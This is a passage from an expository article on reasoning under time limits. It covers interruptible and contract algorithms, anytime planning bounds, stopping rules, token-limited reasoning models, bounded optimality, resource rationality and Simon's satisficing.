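If p_(k+1) is at least as large as p_k for some k, then r ≥ p_k² / (p_k − 1). This fraction is never below 4, because p² − 4p + 4 = (p − 2)² cannot be negative. If the factors p_k instead keep decreasing, they approach a limit, and the same inequality holds for that limit. The fraction equals 4 only at p = 2, which is the factor that doubling approaches.

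A robot looking for an object on a long road, without knowing the direction or the distance, faces nearly the same problem. It has to search a little way in one direction, come back, and search further in the other. Its best strategy may take up to 9 (1 + 2 × 4) times as long as going straight to the object.

With m processors, Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best possible ratio is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

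The ratio is 4 for one processor, about 2.60 for two, 2.12 for three and 1.40 for ten. The m processors achieve it by taking turns starting contracts, each (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before. As processors are added, the ratio approaches 1, and it matters less whether an algorithm is interruptible.

In the three-procedure example, suppose the contracts take 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds on the original machine. The first returns nothing, the next two have time only for r1, and the last has time for r3. On a machine four times as fast, they finish at 0.25, 0.75, 1.75 and 3.75 seconds:

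| Agent | Has 0.2 from | Has 0.5 from | Has 0.7 from | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the deadline, original machine | 2 s | 5 s | 7 s | 0.37 |
| Doubling schedule, original machine | 3 s | never | 15 s (too late) | 0.14 |
| Doubling schedule, four times as fast | 0.75 s | never | 3.75 s | 0.50 |
| r1, r2, r3 in order, twice as fast | 1 s | 3.5 s | 7 s | 0.44 |

The fast machine with the doubling schedule never does worse than the agent that knows the deadline. As the last row shows, doubling the speed is enough here if the designer knows the run times and uses them to choose the list. The factor of four is needed when neither the deadline nor the profile is known.

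Real systems may also slow down less. Zilberstein reports that a program for diagnosing faulty equipment slowed down by a factor of only about 2 when its developer made it interruptible in this way. An algorithm may also be able to reuse work from one contract in the next, which the proof does not account for. Russell and Subramanian use the same doubling schedule to build what they call universal programs.

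However, this guarantee is only relative to the contract algorithm. If that algorithm gives poor answers after an hour, the interruptible version may still give poor answers after four hours.

### Answers that come with a bound

Some planning algorithms can prove how far their current plan is from the best one, even though they have not found the best one. Most of these methods are based on A*, a standard algorithm for finding cheapest paths. A* keeps a list of partial plans. For a partial plan that ends in state n, g(n) is its cost so far and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate must never be too high. For a road journey, the straight-line distance to the destination would do. A* always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of

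f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

and the first complete plan it selects in this way is the cheapest.

*Weighted* A* uses g(n) + w × h(n) instead, with w greater than 1. The weight makes the search favor partial plans that seem close to the goal, so it usually finds a complete plan sooner. That plan costs at most w times as much as the cheapest one. To see why, let C be the cheapest cost. Until the search ends, its list always contains some partial plan that is the beginning of a cheapest plan. (The search must replace a partial plan whenever it finds a cheaper way to the same state.) For that partial plan,

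g(n) + w × h(n) ≤ w × (g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w × C

A complete plan has no remaining cost, so its priority equals its cost. The search selects it only when nothing on the list has a lower priority, so its cost is at most w × C.

Anytime Repairing A*, or ARA*, repeats a weighted A* search with smaller and smaller weights. One schedule that Lemons and colleagues tested uses 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. If the agent interrupts the search after the pass with weight 2, it has a plan whose cost is at most twice the optimal cost. After the pass with weight 1, the plan is optimal. Between passes, the algorithm reorders its existing list instead of starting from scratch.

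A planner can often prove a tighter bound by comparing the incumbent with the lowest f(n) on its list. Suppose the incumbent costs 120 and the lowest f(n) is 100. Any cheaper plan would have to continue one of the partial plans on the list, so no plan can cost less than 100, and the incumbent costs at most 20% more than the best plan.

Similar bounds exist for planning under partial observation, where finding the best plan is usually infeasible. Planners for these problems explore only some branches of a tree of possible actions and observations. POMCP, which is widely used, guarantees only that it would approach the best plan if it ran forever. DESPOT gives a bound that holds only with some probability. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) derives bounds that hold with certainty and that the planner can calculate at any time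 from the branches it has explored.

A planner can bound the value of each action by assuming the best and the worst about every future it has not explored. Suppose the total reward must lie between −10 and 10. For action a, the explored futures have a combined probability of 0.9 and contribute 6 to the average reward. The other 0.1 can contribute anything from −1 to 1, so the value of a is between 5 and 7. For action b, the explored futures have a combined probability of 0.8 and contribute 1, so its value is between −1 and 3. Action b is certainly worse than a, so the planner can stop exploring it. Once only one action is left, the planner has found the best action and can stop, even if most of the tree is unexplored.

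The method requires a finite number of states, actions and observations. It also requires the actual probabilities in the model, whereas many other planners need only a simulator. Two papers from 2026 adapt the approach. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* shrinks the tree by planning some steps as if the agent would ignore new observations. If the resulting bounds overlap, the planner refines the tree until they don't. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* covers fully observable problems in which the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Its bounds never loosen as the planner samples more outcomes, even if the recommended action changes.

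A measured profile is much weaker evidence than a proven bound, because it describes only the inputs that someone tested. Lemons and colleagues compared ARA* with their own algorithm, triangle search, which widens and deepens a beam search step by step. On 24-tile sliding puzzles, triangle search had the best average quality at nearly every moment. When the task was to sort a stack of 50 pancakes by flipping parts of it, at least one version of ARA* had solved every test problem before triangle search had solved any. Someone who had measured profiles only on the sliding puzzles would have chosen the wrong algorithm for the pancakes.

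A proven bound holds for every problem that satisfies its assumptions, but the assumptions can fail. If the estimate h(n) is sometimes too high, or the map is wrong, weighted A* may exceed its factor without warning. A bound can also be very loose. Zilberstein's path planner produced routes about 10% longer than the shortest in about 30% of the time a standard search needed. A user might prefer this to a proof that the route is at most twice as long as necessary.

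### Deciding when to stop

An interruptible algorithm leaves open who should interrupt it. Sometimes a deadline does, but often the agent has to decide for itself, because further thought might improve its answer while the world moves on. Zilberstein's rule is to continue for another short interval Δt only if the *value of computation* is positive:

VOC = V(t + Δt) − V(t) − cost of the interval

Here V(t) is the expected value of the answer after t seconds of computing. Zilberstein proves that the rule is optimal for very short intervals if each further second improves the answer by less than the one before, and the loss from each second of delay never shrinks. Under these conditions, once the improvement stops outweighing the loss, it cannot outweigh it later.

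The rule can fail when improvement comes in jumps, as in the three-procedure example. Suppose each second of computing lowers the agent's utility by 0.05. One second is too short to produce an answer, so under the rule, the agent stops immediately with nothing. Running r3 to the end would have given it a net utility of 0.35. The agent should instead choose the whole computing time in advance, which for r3 is 7 seconds. Zilberstein shows that a fixed computing time is optimal if the agent can predict both the future value of an answer and its quality. When it cannot, as in trading stocks or driving on a highway, it has to keep monitoring.

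Monitoring also takes time. Eric Hansen and Zilberstein addressed this in 2001 with a method that computes a policy beforehand from the probabilities that an answer of one quality will improve to another. For each current quality and elapsed time, the policy sets how much longer to compute and whether to check again afterwards or stop. The method plans over the whole computation, so it can allow time for a late jump in quality.

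The decision becomes harder when several computations, such as a robot's vision and path planning, compete for time. Zilberstein proves that finding the best way to divide time among them is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. An efficient method does exist if no component's output feeds into more than one other component, each component has few inputs, and better inputs always give better outputs. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves hardness results for other versions, including dividing time between anytime algorithms working on separate problems. These results confirm the difficulty with Good's proposal that an agent account for the time and effort its own deliberation takes.

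In some problems, the agent doesn't know its deadline until it has a plan. A traveler who might take a train or a taxi has to leave in time for whichever one the final plan uses. Researchers call this *situated temporal planning*. Shahaf Shperberg and colleagues modeled it as a repeated choice among several searches, each working on a different partial plan. Each search has a probability distribution for the computing time it still needs and another for the latest time its plan could start. At every step, the planner gives the next unit of computing time to one search.

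*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which dividing planning time equally is the worst choice. A plan to take the train needs 8 more minutes of planning, and a plan to take a taxi needs either 4 or 8, with equal probability. If the planner splits its time equally between them, neither plan will be ready in time to use, so it has to risk neglecting one. The model also lets the agent start acting before its plan is complete. This gives it more time to plan, but an early action may rule out the plan it would have preferred.

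Another way out is to plan for every possible starting time in advance. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, describe a delivery robot waiting for a chef to finish a meal. A fast road takes 10 minutes and a slow one takes 20, but a freight train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. The robot can store this plan while it waits:

| Departure | Best plan | Arrival |
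|---|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes later |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | Take the slow road | 20 minutes later |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train to pass, then take the fast road | 3:50 |
| After 3:40 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes later |

When the meal is ready, the robot only has to look up the stored plan for that time. Plans that cover every contingency usually grow far too large to store. Thomas and colleagues prove that this plan grows at most in proportion to the size of the problem, provided that each action takes a fixed time and is either possible or impossible at any given moment. In their tests with moving obstacles, agents that replanned whenever the start time changed often failed on hard problems, while agents with a stored plan could act at once. The method assumes that the robot knows how every obstacle will move, so a late train would make the stored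 plan wrong.

### Language models with limited time to reason

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning often gives better answers. Generation time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, so researchers can study deadlines by limiting tokens. Whether these models count as interruptible depends on what happens when someone cuts their reasoning short.

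In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They let each model finish its reasoning, then cut the same reasoning off after 10%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and made the model answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning, as it should for an anytime algorithm, but there were exceptions. On programming tasks, for example, the model Magistral did slightly better when cut off late in its reasoning than when allowed to finish.

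The interruptions often failed to stop the computation. On hard problems, models that had to answer early sometimes wrote answers up to ten times as long as usual, because they continued reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they did so in code comments. A plot of accuracy against reasoning tokens leaves out this extra time, so it understates how long the early answers took. When asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard tasks fell by up to 30%.

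Performance profiles can also fall substantially. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) measured seven models at a series of token limits in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B averaged 43.5% across the limits but scored only 28.4% at the last one. Its profile must have fallen, because a profile that never falls cannot end below its average. Other models improved with more tokens. Grok-3, for example, averaged 11.1% on competition mathematics and ended at 24.0%.

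Zhang and colleagues summarize each profile in an *Anytime Index*, which is higher for models that reach good answers early. Because the index uses the best score up to each limit, it does not fall when later answers are worse, and an agent could match it only if it knew when to stop.

Results from robot planning are less clear. Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, gave a small language model 100 simulated cooking tasks and varied the number of tokens it could use to think before each action:

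| Token limit | 30 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 450 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 5% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 14% |

With unlimited thinking, the model completed only 6% of the tasks. The dips at 450 and 900 tokens might mean that the limit cut off the reasoning at a bad point, but they could easily be chance. With 100 tasks, a measured success rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The overall rise from 0% to 14% is much harder to attribute to chance.

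Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count unfinished answers. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, asked one model the same number theory question several times. One attempt reached the correct answer after 1,478 tokens, another gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and a third was still calculating when it reached the 4,096-token limit. If 30 of 100 attempts finish within a limit and 27 of those are correct, accuracy among finished answers is 90%, but the user gets a correct answer only 27% of the time.

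The probability of finishing correctly within a limit cannot fall as the limit rises, because a finished answer stays finished, but a computation may reach its limit with no answer. Jiang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts this probability for a new question, and used it to choose a language model and token limit before generating anything. At hypothetical prices, this method cut the average cost by 53% compared with a strong alternative, while the share of questions answered correctly in time fell from 97.3% to 96.4%.

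Training can improve the profile itself. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model without telling it when its reasoning will end, and rewards it for accuracy at randomly chosen limits. The largest gain for a model with 7 billion parameters was about 5 percentage points. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) writes the objective as

J = average over questions q and limits b of r(q, reasoning cut off after b tokens)

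where r is the reward for the answer. This is a promise about averages. A model can score well on it and still do badly at one particular limit, if it does well enough at the others.

In these experiments, the question usually stays the same while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces three games that continue whether or not the model has answered. In one, the player crosses a busy road and keeps going in the same direction if the model has not chosen a move in time. When the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the average score of an agent that always finished its reasoning dropped from 0.92 to 0.05.

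Cutting off the reasoning did not help, because the model then usually produced no valid move. It behaved like a contract algorithm given the wrong time allowance. Wen and colleagues did better by running two models in parallel. One plans at length, while the other reads the unfinished plan and the latest state of the game and chooses a move in time. The combination's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

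*PACE* instead lets a robot think about its next action while it carries out the current one. If the current action takes 4 seconds and the model generates 150 tokens per second, the model gets about 540 tokens for thinking, after subtracting time for delays and writing the answer. The prompt includes this allowance and the system enforces a somewhat higher limit, so the model works under a contract. Thinking time fell from 1,335 seconds per task to 193, and about two thirds of that overlapped with the robot's movements. The success rate was 10% instead of 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

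An agent can also learn when thinking is worth the delay. In *When Should a Robot Think?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to decide at each step whether a robot should act or first consult a language model, and how many tokens to allow. The reward counts completed tasks and subtracts a penalty for each second of delay, so the network learns to approximate the value of computation. In a simulated household, this method had a similar success rate to consulting the model at every step and cut the time spent on language-model reasoning by more than 60%.

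Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained the reasoning model itself in games that keep running while it reasons. They inserted each new game state into the model's reasoning as it appeared, so that the model would not plan for a situation that had already passed. When the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50, their model lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of tasks it had trained on and 31% on a new kind. A model trained in games that pause lost at least 97%. In the game Snake, at 50 tokens per step, a model trained under that limit from the start scored 0.60 on familiar tasks, while one whose limit was gradually reduced from 1,600 tokens during training scored 0.85.

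## The best program for the machine

Liu and colleagues trained a robot to think only when the benefit outweighed the delay. I. J. Good had described the ideal behind this training decades earlier. Whether any agent can meet it depends on whether the ideal applies to each decision separately or to the program that makes all the decisions.

### Charging the agent for its own thinking

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational choice take time and effort to apply, so an agent has an interest in keeping those costs down. In 1971 Good distinguished *type I rationality*, which ignores the costs, from *type II rationality*, which subtracts them. For each decision, a type II rational agent picks the combination of deliberation and action with the highest value of

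expected utility of the action − cost of the deliberation that selects it

An example from the statistician Leonard Savage shows why it matters to subtract the cost of computation. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so the ordinary theory requires them to work it out, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In 1967 Savage asked whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

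Choosing the best deliberation also takes deliberation. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, explains this with notation from the economist John Conlisk. Let P be a decision problem, such as choosing a chess move. Let F(P) be the larger problem that includes the effort of solving P, such as choosing which positions to examine before moving. Solving F(P) takes effort too, so the agent should instead solve F(F(P)), and so on forever. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of resources between planning a computation and carrying it out, since planning leaves less for the computation itself.

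Some theorists have tried to resolve the regress by showing that the problems converge to a limit and telling the agent to take the best option there. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that this limit is very relevant to the problems real agents face, because each further level takes much more effort to solve and soon adds very little. One such attempt, by the economist Philippe Mongin, found a solution only for agents whose deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world.

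Thorstad prefers to treat each level as a separate problem with its own best solution. At the twelfth level, for example, the best solution may be not to deliberate at all. This removes the threat of paradox, but it doesn't tell a designer how to build a type II rational agent. According to Das, nearly all algorithms that account for the resources used in thinking do so at one level and ignore the resources used in that accounting.

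### How checking a solution makes it worse

A related difficulty arises in search algorithms, where the quality of a solution depends partly on how long it takes to find. Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, illustrate this with a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant and safe plan in 3 days, and another can produce a somewhat risky one in under 3 hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly take the safe one. But the general has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, and if time is short enough, the quick colonel is the better choice.

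Hansson and Mayer then argue that no search algorithm can guarantee the best solution in this sense, which counts both the length of the path and the cost of the search. They assume that an algorithm can determine what an action does only by generating the state it leads to, and that every generated state adds to the cost. To return the best solution, the algorithm must generate every state on its path. It must not generate any other state, because finding the same path without the extra state would have been better. But an algorithm that generates only the states on the path has not examined any alternatives, so it cannot rule out a shorter path.

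Suppose the shortest path has 10 steps that cost 1 each, and generating a state costs 0.01. A search that goes straight down this path has a total cost of 10.10. A search that generates 1,000 states to confirm that no shorter path exists returns the same path at a total cost of 20. Guaranteeing the shortest path at the lower cost would require knowing the answer in advance.

This argument compares every search with the luckiest possible one. A search that costs 10.10 has guessed correctly ten times in a row, and the rule behind those guesses would probably do badly on other problems. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee for each problem separately, but not a program with the lowest average cost over many problems. Hansson and Mayer themselves recommend maximizing expected utility instead of guaranteeing the best solution.

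### Choosing the program instead of the action

Bounded optimality applies the maximum to programs. Horvitz used the term in 1987, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, and Russell and Subramanian gave it a formal definition. They score a program l on machine M by the utility of what happens when it runs, averaged over the environments the designer expects:

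V(l, M, **E**) = sum over environments E of p(E) × U(history that l produces on M in E)

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and U is the utility function. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest score:

l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, **E**) over all programs l that run on M

Some program can always meet this requirement. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest score. The definition also ranks the programs that fall short. A strong chess engine may not be the best program for its computer, but it scores far better than a program that searches until its time runs out.

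The regress stops because the designer chooses the program before the agent starts running. The program may still reason about its own reasoning, but only if this improves its score. Russell and Subramanian note that bounded optimality and type II rationality coincide when a designer builds an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

Moral philosophers made a similar shift from judging individual acts to judging general rules for acting, although their reasons had little to do with computation. Daniel Dennett's "Moral First Aid Manual" comes closer to bounded optimality in its discussion of how a philosophy department should select PhD students. Dennett concludes that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, and Russell and Subramanian expect the same of bounded-optimal programs.

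### The best list of procedures

Russell and Subramanian consider agents that, like the one with three procedures, run a fixed list of procedures and act on the best finished answer. For each kind of time dependence, they prove which programs are bounded optimal for these agents.

If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality q among those that finish in time. If each second reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − c × t, where t is its running time in seconds. In both cases the designer knows which answer the agent will use, so running another procedure first only causes delay.

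A stochastic deadline can make a longer list worthwhile, because an early answer is insurance against an early deadline. The list should be in order of increasing quality, since a worse procedure after a better one contributes nothing. These are the scores for the original example, where the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds:

| List | No answer | Answer worth 0.2 | Answer worth 0.5 | Answer worth 0.7 | Expected reward |
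|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 20% | 80% | – | – | 0.16 |
| r2 | 50% | – | 50% | – | 0.25 |
| r3 | 70% | – | – | 30% | 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 20% | 50% | 30% | – | 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 20% | 70% | – | 10% | 0.21 |

Adding r3 after r2 changes nothing, because r3 could not finish within 10 seconds.

The best score is 0.25, which both r2 alone and r1 followed by r2 achieve. Running r1 first scores 0.2 in the half of cases where the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which adds 0.10. It also delays r2 by 2 seconds, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The two programs are therefore equally good under bounded optimality, although r2 alone produces an answer 50% of the time and r1 followed by r2 produces one 80% of the time.

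The tie depends on treating a missing answer as worth exactly 0. If a missing answer were worth −1, r2 alone would score −0.25 and the longer list would score 0.05. A designer who cares how often the agent has no answer must include this in the utility function, because the program is chosen only to maximize that function.

With many procedures, listing every program is impractical. Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. Number the procedures in order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest expected reward of any list that ends with procedure i at time t. Then

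S(i, t) = max over k < i of [ S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) × (1 − P(t)) ]

where t_i is the run time of procedure i, q_i is its quality, P(t) is the probability that the deadline has come by time t, and k = 0 stands for having no answer yet. The last term is the value of the improvement. Finishing procedure i raises the quality of the available answer from q_k to q_i, but this helps only if the deadline has not yet come.

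In the example, r1 finishes at 2 seconds, so S(1, 2) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding r2 gives S(2, 7) = 0.16 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.25. Starting with r2 gives S(2, 5) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the two choices tie, as before.

For n procedures with a total run time of L, the method takes on the order of n² × L steps. With 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 time units, this is about 1.3 million steps, compared with about a trillion ordered lists. Uniform and exponential deadline distributions allow faster methods whose run time does not depend on L. For arbitrary distributions, John Binder showed that any algorithm that can only look up values of P(t) needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

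### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested these results in a simulation of their mail sorter, which reads the zip code on each letter to choose a bin. A correct bin is worth 1 and a wrong bin 0. The machine can also reject a letter, which takes no time and is worth between 0 and 1. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter, which a signal announces.

The designer can choose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads the zip code correctly with probability

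1 − e^(−0.9t)

which is 59% after 1 second, 83% after 2, 93% after 3 and 99% after 5. Russell and Subramanian chose this curve for the simulation and did not measure it on real networks. They compared four programs: the bounded-optimal sequence of networks, the best single network, the network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, and the network that finishes before the next letter 90% of the time. All four could reject a letter if no network had finished.

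The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about 6 letters per minute. At that rate the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second, with no extra hardware. The two rules of thumb did well only at some arrival rates. The 90% rule did poorly when letters came 3 seconds apart or less, but matched the best single network above 4 seconds, because the slower networks are almost equally accurate. The rule based on the average gap matched the best single network when letters came at most 2 seconds apart, but did far worse when the average gap exceeded 5 seconds.

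The sequence was most useful when arrivals were unpredictable. In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap at 20 seconds and changed how widely the gaps were spread around it. As the spread grew, the best sequence performed about as well as before, but its advantage over the best single network increased. A designer who uses only one network must accept either rejected letters when the gap is short or less accurate reading when it is long.

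### As good as any rival on a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to details. If r1 were worth 0.21 instead of 0.20, running r1 before r2 would be the only optimal choice, and at 0.19 it would no longer be optimal. Complexity theorists avoid this kind of sensitivity by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian adapt the idea to agents. Let V*(l, M, n) be the program's worst score in any environment of complexity n. A program l is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

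V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program has the right basic design if a fixed increase in speed is enough to make it as good as any rival on the original machine, however complex the environment. The extra speed goes to the machine because simply allowing the program more time would not work, since these programs decide for themselves how long to run.

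Another version uses average scores and fits the three-procedure example. Running r3 alone is not bounded optimal, because it scores only 0.21. On a machine 9% faster it scores just over 0.25, so it qualifies with k = 1.09. Running r1 alone never qualifies, because its score stays below 0.2 however fast the machine is.

Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with an asymptotically bounded optimal program only if k were not enormous. With k near 10^50, even the exhaustive chess program might qualify. For ordinary computing problems, where the program must give a correct answer and sooner is better, they prove that asymptotic bounded optimality is equivalent to the usual notion of an optimal algorithm, one whose running time grows as slowly as possible.

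A designer may not know which kind of deadline the agent will face. A *universal* program is asymptotically bounded optimal for a family of time dependences, as long as they all rank the actions in the same order. Russell and Subramanian build one by running the best program for each deadline in turn, using the doubling schedule that makes contract algorithms interruptible. This requires the same fourfold increase in machine speed, multiplied by any extra speed the individual programs need.

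The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops at the signal. If each second of delay makes the result less valuable, the designer must supply an aspiration level, a quality at which the program stops and acts. On the simulated mail sorter, a universal program with a machine four times as fast was faster and more accurate than the best program on the original machine at every arrival rate tested. The faster machine is a good bargain if it costs less than finding out how the letters arrive.

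### When nobody knows the best program

Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal for designers but points out that, for any reasonably complex problem, the best program is very hard to find, and a designer who found it might be unable to prove it was the best. Bounded optimality therefore shifts the difficulty from the agent to the designer. Russell and Subramanian concede that their agents are very simple and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in larger classes of programs.

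Das replies by requiring the best *known* program. Designers should use the algorithm they would choose if they had to give it control of their own behavior in that domain. They can check this requirement because comparing two programs does not require knowing the best possible one. However, if someone finds a better program, an agent that meets the requirement today may fail it next year, even though neither its code nor its environment has changed.

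A designer can sometimes limit how far a program falls short of the optimum without knowing the exact optimum. Suppose a learning algorithm produces one procedure for each run time, each within ε of the best possible procedure with that run time, and estimates each procedure's quality to within ε_q. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with high probability, the list built from these estimates scores at most ε + 2ε_q below the bounded-optimal program. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen list and underrate a better one. The result bounds regret against feasible programs and assumes that the designer knows the run times and the distribution of deadlines.

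That last assumption raises another of Das's objections, that a program can be best only for some expected set of problems and that there is no obvious way to choose the set. Suppose the designer of the three-procedure agent expects deadlines up to 10 seconds, in which case running r2 alone and running r1 first tie. If the deadlines actually fall between 0 and 4 seconds, running r2 alone never produces an answer and earns 0, while running r1 first earns 0.10, the best possible score.

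Das gives an example of a precisely defined task that still doesn't determine which problems the agent will face. An agent called Mary sees 100 cases, predicts yes or no for each, and learns the right answer after each prediction. Calculating the ideal predictions would take too long, but several standard learning algorithms are fast enough. Which one does best depends on what kind of pattern the cases follow, which Mary doesn't yet know. Das recommends testing agents on problems as realistic as possible, because what matters is how they perform in use. Scoring programs by their worst-case performance removes the need for probabilities, but the designer still has to decide which environments to include.

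Testing one task at a time can also mislead. An agent that holds conversations, orders food and buys plane tickets has to share one machine among these tasks. The best program overall may therefore be worse at each task than a program that uses the whole machine for that task alone.

### When the best program is not good enough

Bounded optimality does not require any minimum level of performance. If the three-procedure agent runs on a machine five times slower, r1 takes 10 seconds, r2 takes 25 and r3 takes 35, so none can finish before the deadline. Every program then scores 0, so every program is bounded optimal, including one that does nothing.

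The same problem is dangerous in a self-driving car. If the car's computer is too slow to recognize a pedestrian in time, the best program for that computer may still hit people. Giving collisions a very large negative utility helps if the car is still parked, because a program that refuses to drive would then score best. If the car is already on a highway, every available program may be dangerous, and the best program is only the least bad of them. A specification could therefore require the builder to choose a machine on which some program can reach a minimum score or stay within a safety envelope.

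A good program can also produce a bad action. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Relying on quick answers may be a sensible policy, because double-checking them all would take more effort than avoiding the occasional mistake is worth. Thorstad argues that the 10-cent answer is still irrational, and that people should judge the policy and the answer separately. Foster suggests instead that the quality of an agent's decision may itself depend on the information, time and resources it had.

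Judging an agent's actions separately from its program helps the builder, because someone investigating an accident can call an action wrong without having to show that a better program existed. Proof that the program was bounded optimal would mean that no change to the software could have improved average performance on that machine. Preventing similar accidents might then require a faster machine, an easier environment or a different utility function.

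### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists have since adopted bounded optimality as a theory of the mind, which they call *resource rationality*. Resource-rational analysis treats human shortcuts in reasoning as possible ways to think well with a limited brain, whereas psychologists had often treated them as departures from rationality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes its main change to earlier work of this kind as including the cost of cognitive resources explicitly in the agent's utility function.

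This approach can be used to derive good strategies for thinking. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) explains that finding the best strategy can be treated as a sequential decision problem. At each step, the agent either uses more resources on another computation or stops and acts on the results so far. Such a strategy can be more flexible than Russell and Subramanian's fixed lists. For example, a mail sorter could send off a neatly written letter after running one fast network, and run a slower network only if the first result was uncertain.

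The same paper recommends the approach to engineers who need to predict what people will do. With enough data, neural networks predict human choices better than the best theories from psychology and economics, but they need orders of magnitude more data than researchers had previously collected. Assuming that people make good use of limited resources narrows the possible explanations of their choices. Some proposals for AI safety also use resource rationality, because a system meant to serve people has to allow for their limited ability to think things through.

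When a theory that explains behavior becomes a requirement for an artificial agent, the designer has to set the penalty for computation before seeing what the agent does, for example as a fixed amount per second or per token. Someone who sets the penalty afterward can make many poor decisions look optimal by assuming that it would have outweighed the benefit of further thought.

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures deliberation by dividing the effort an agent uses by the minimum that would have been enough. An agent that uses 5,000 tokens where 1,000 would do has used five times the necessary effort. By this standard, an agent that eliminates every conceivable risk on a trivial task is irrational, because it has ignored the effort its own thinking takes. The minimum has to come from an oracle, a reference that specifies how much effort each task needs. Evaluators can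 construct one for a set of test tasks, but an agent facing a new task has to estimate the minimum.

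## Thresholds: requiring a good enough outcome

A satisficing threshold is a fixed minimum quality that an outcome must meet to be acceptable. Bounded optimality ranks programs without setting such a minimum. Outcomes that meet the threshold are not ranked against each other. For example, a delivery robot that has to return before its battery runs out can take any route that is short enough, even if a shorter one exists.

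### Searching until something is good enough

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In one example, someone selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price. The seller sorts prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, rather than assigning a value to each, and takes the first satisfactory offer. Psychologists call the boundary an *aspiration level*. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) notes that Simon introduced the word "satisficing" only in 1956, in an article about how an organism with very limited mental abilities could find enough to live on.

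Looking for a good option can take far less computation than looking for the best one. Simon tried this on two chess positions from the middle of a game. Eight moves by each player can produce about 10^24 sequences. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences, because he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position and then checked whether the opponent had a reply that spoiled it.

Simon gave two replies to the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. First, the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, so the two prices are never available together. Second, money above a certain amount may be worth so little to the seller that treating all high prices as equal is a reasonable approximation.

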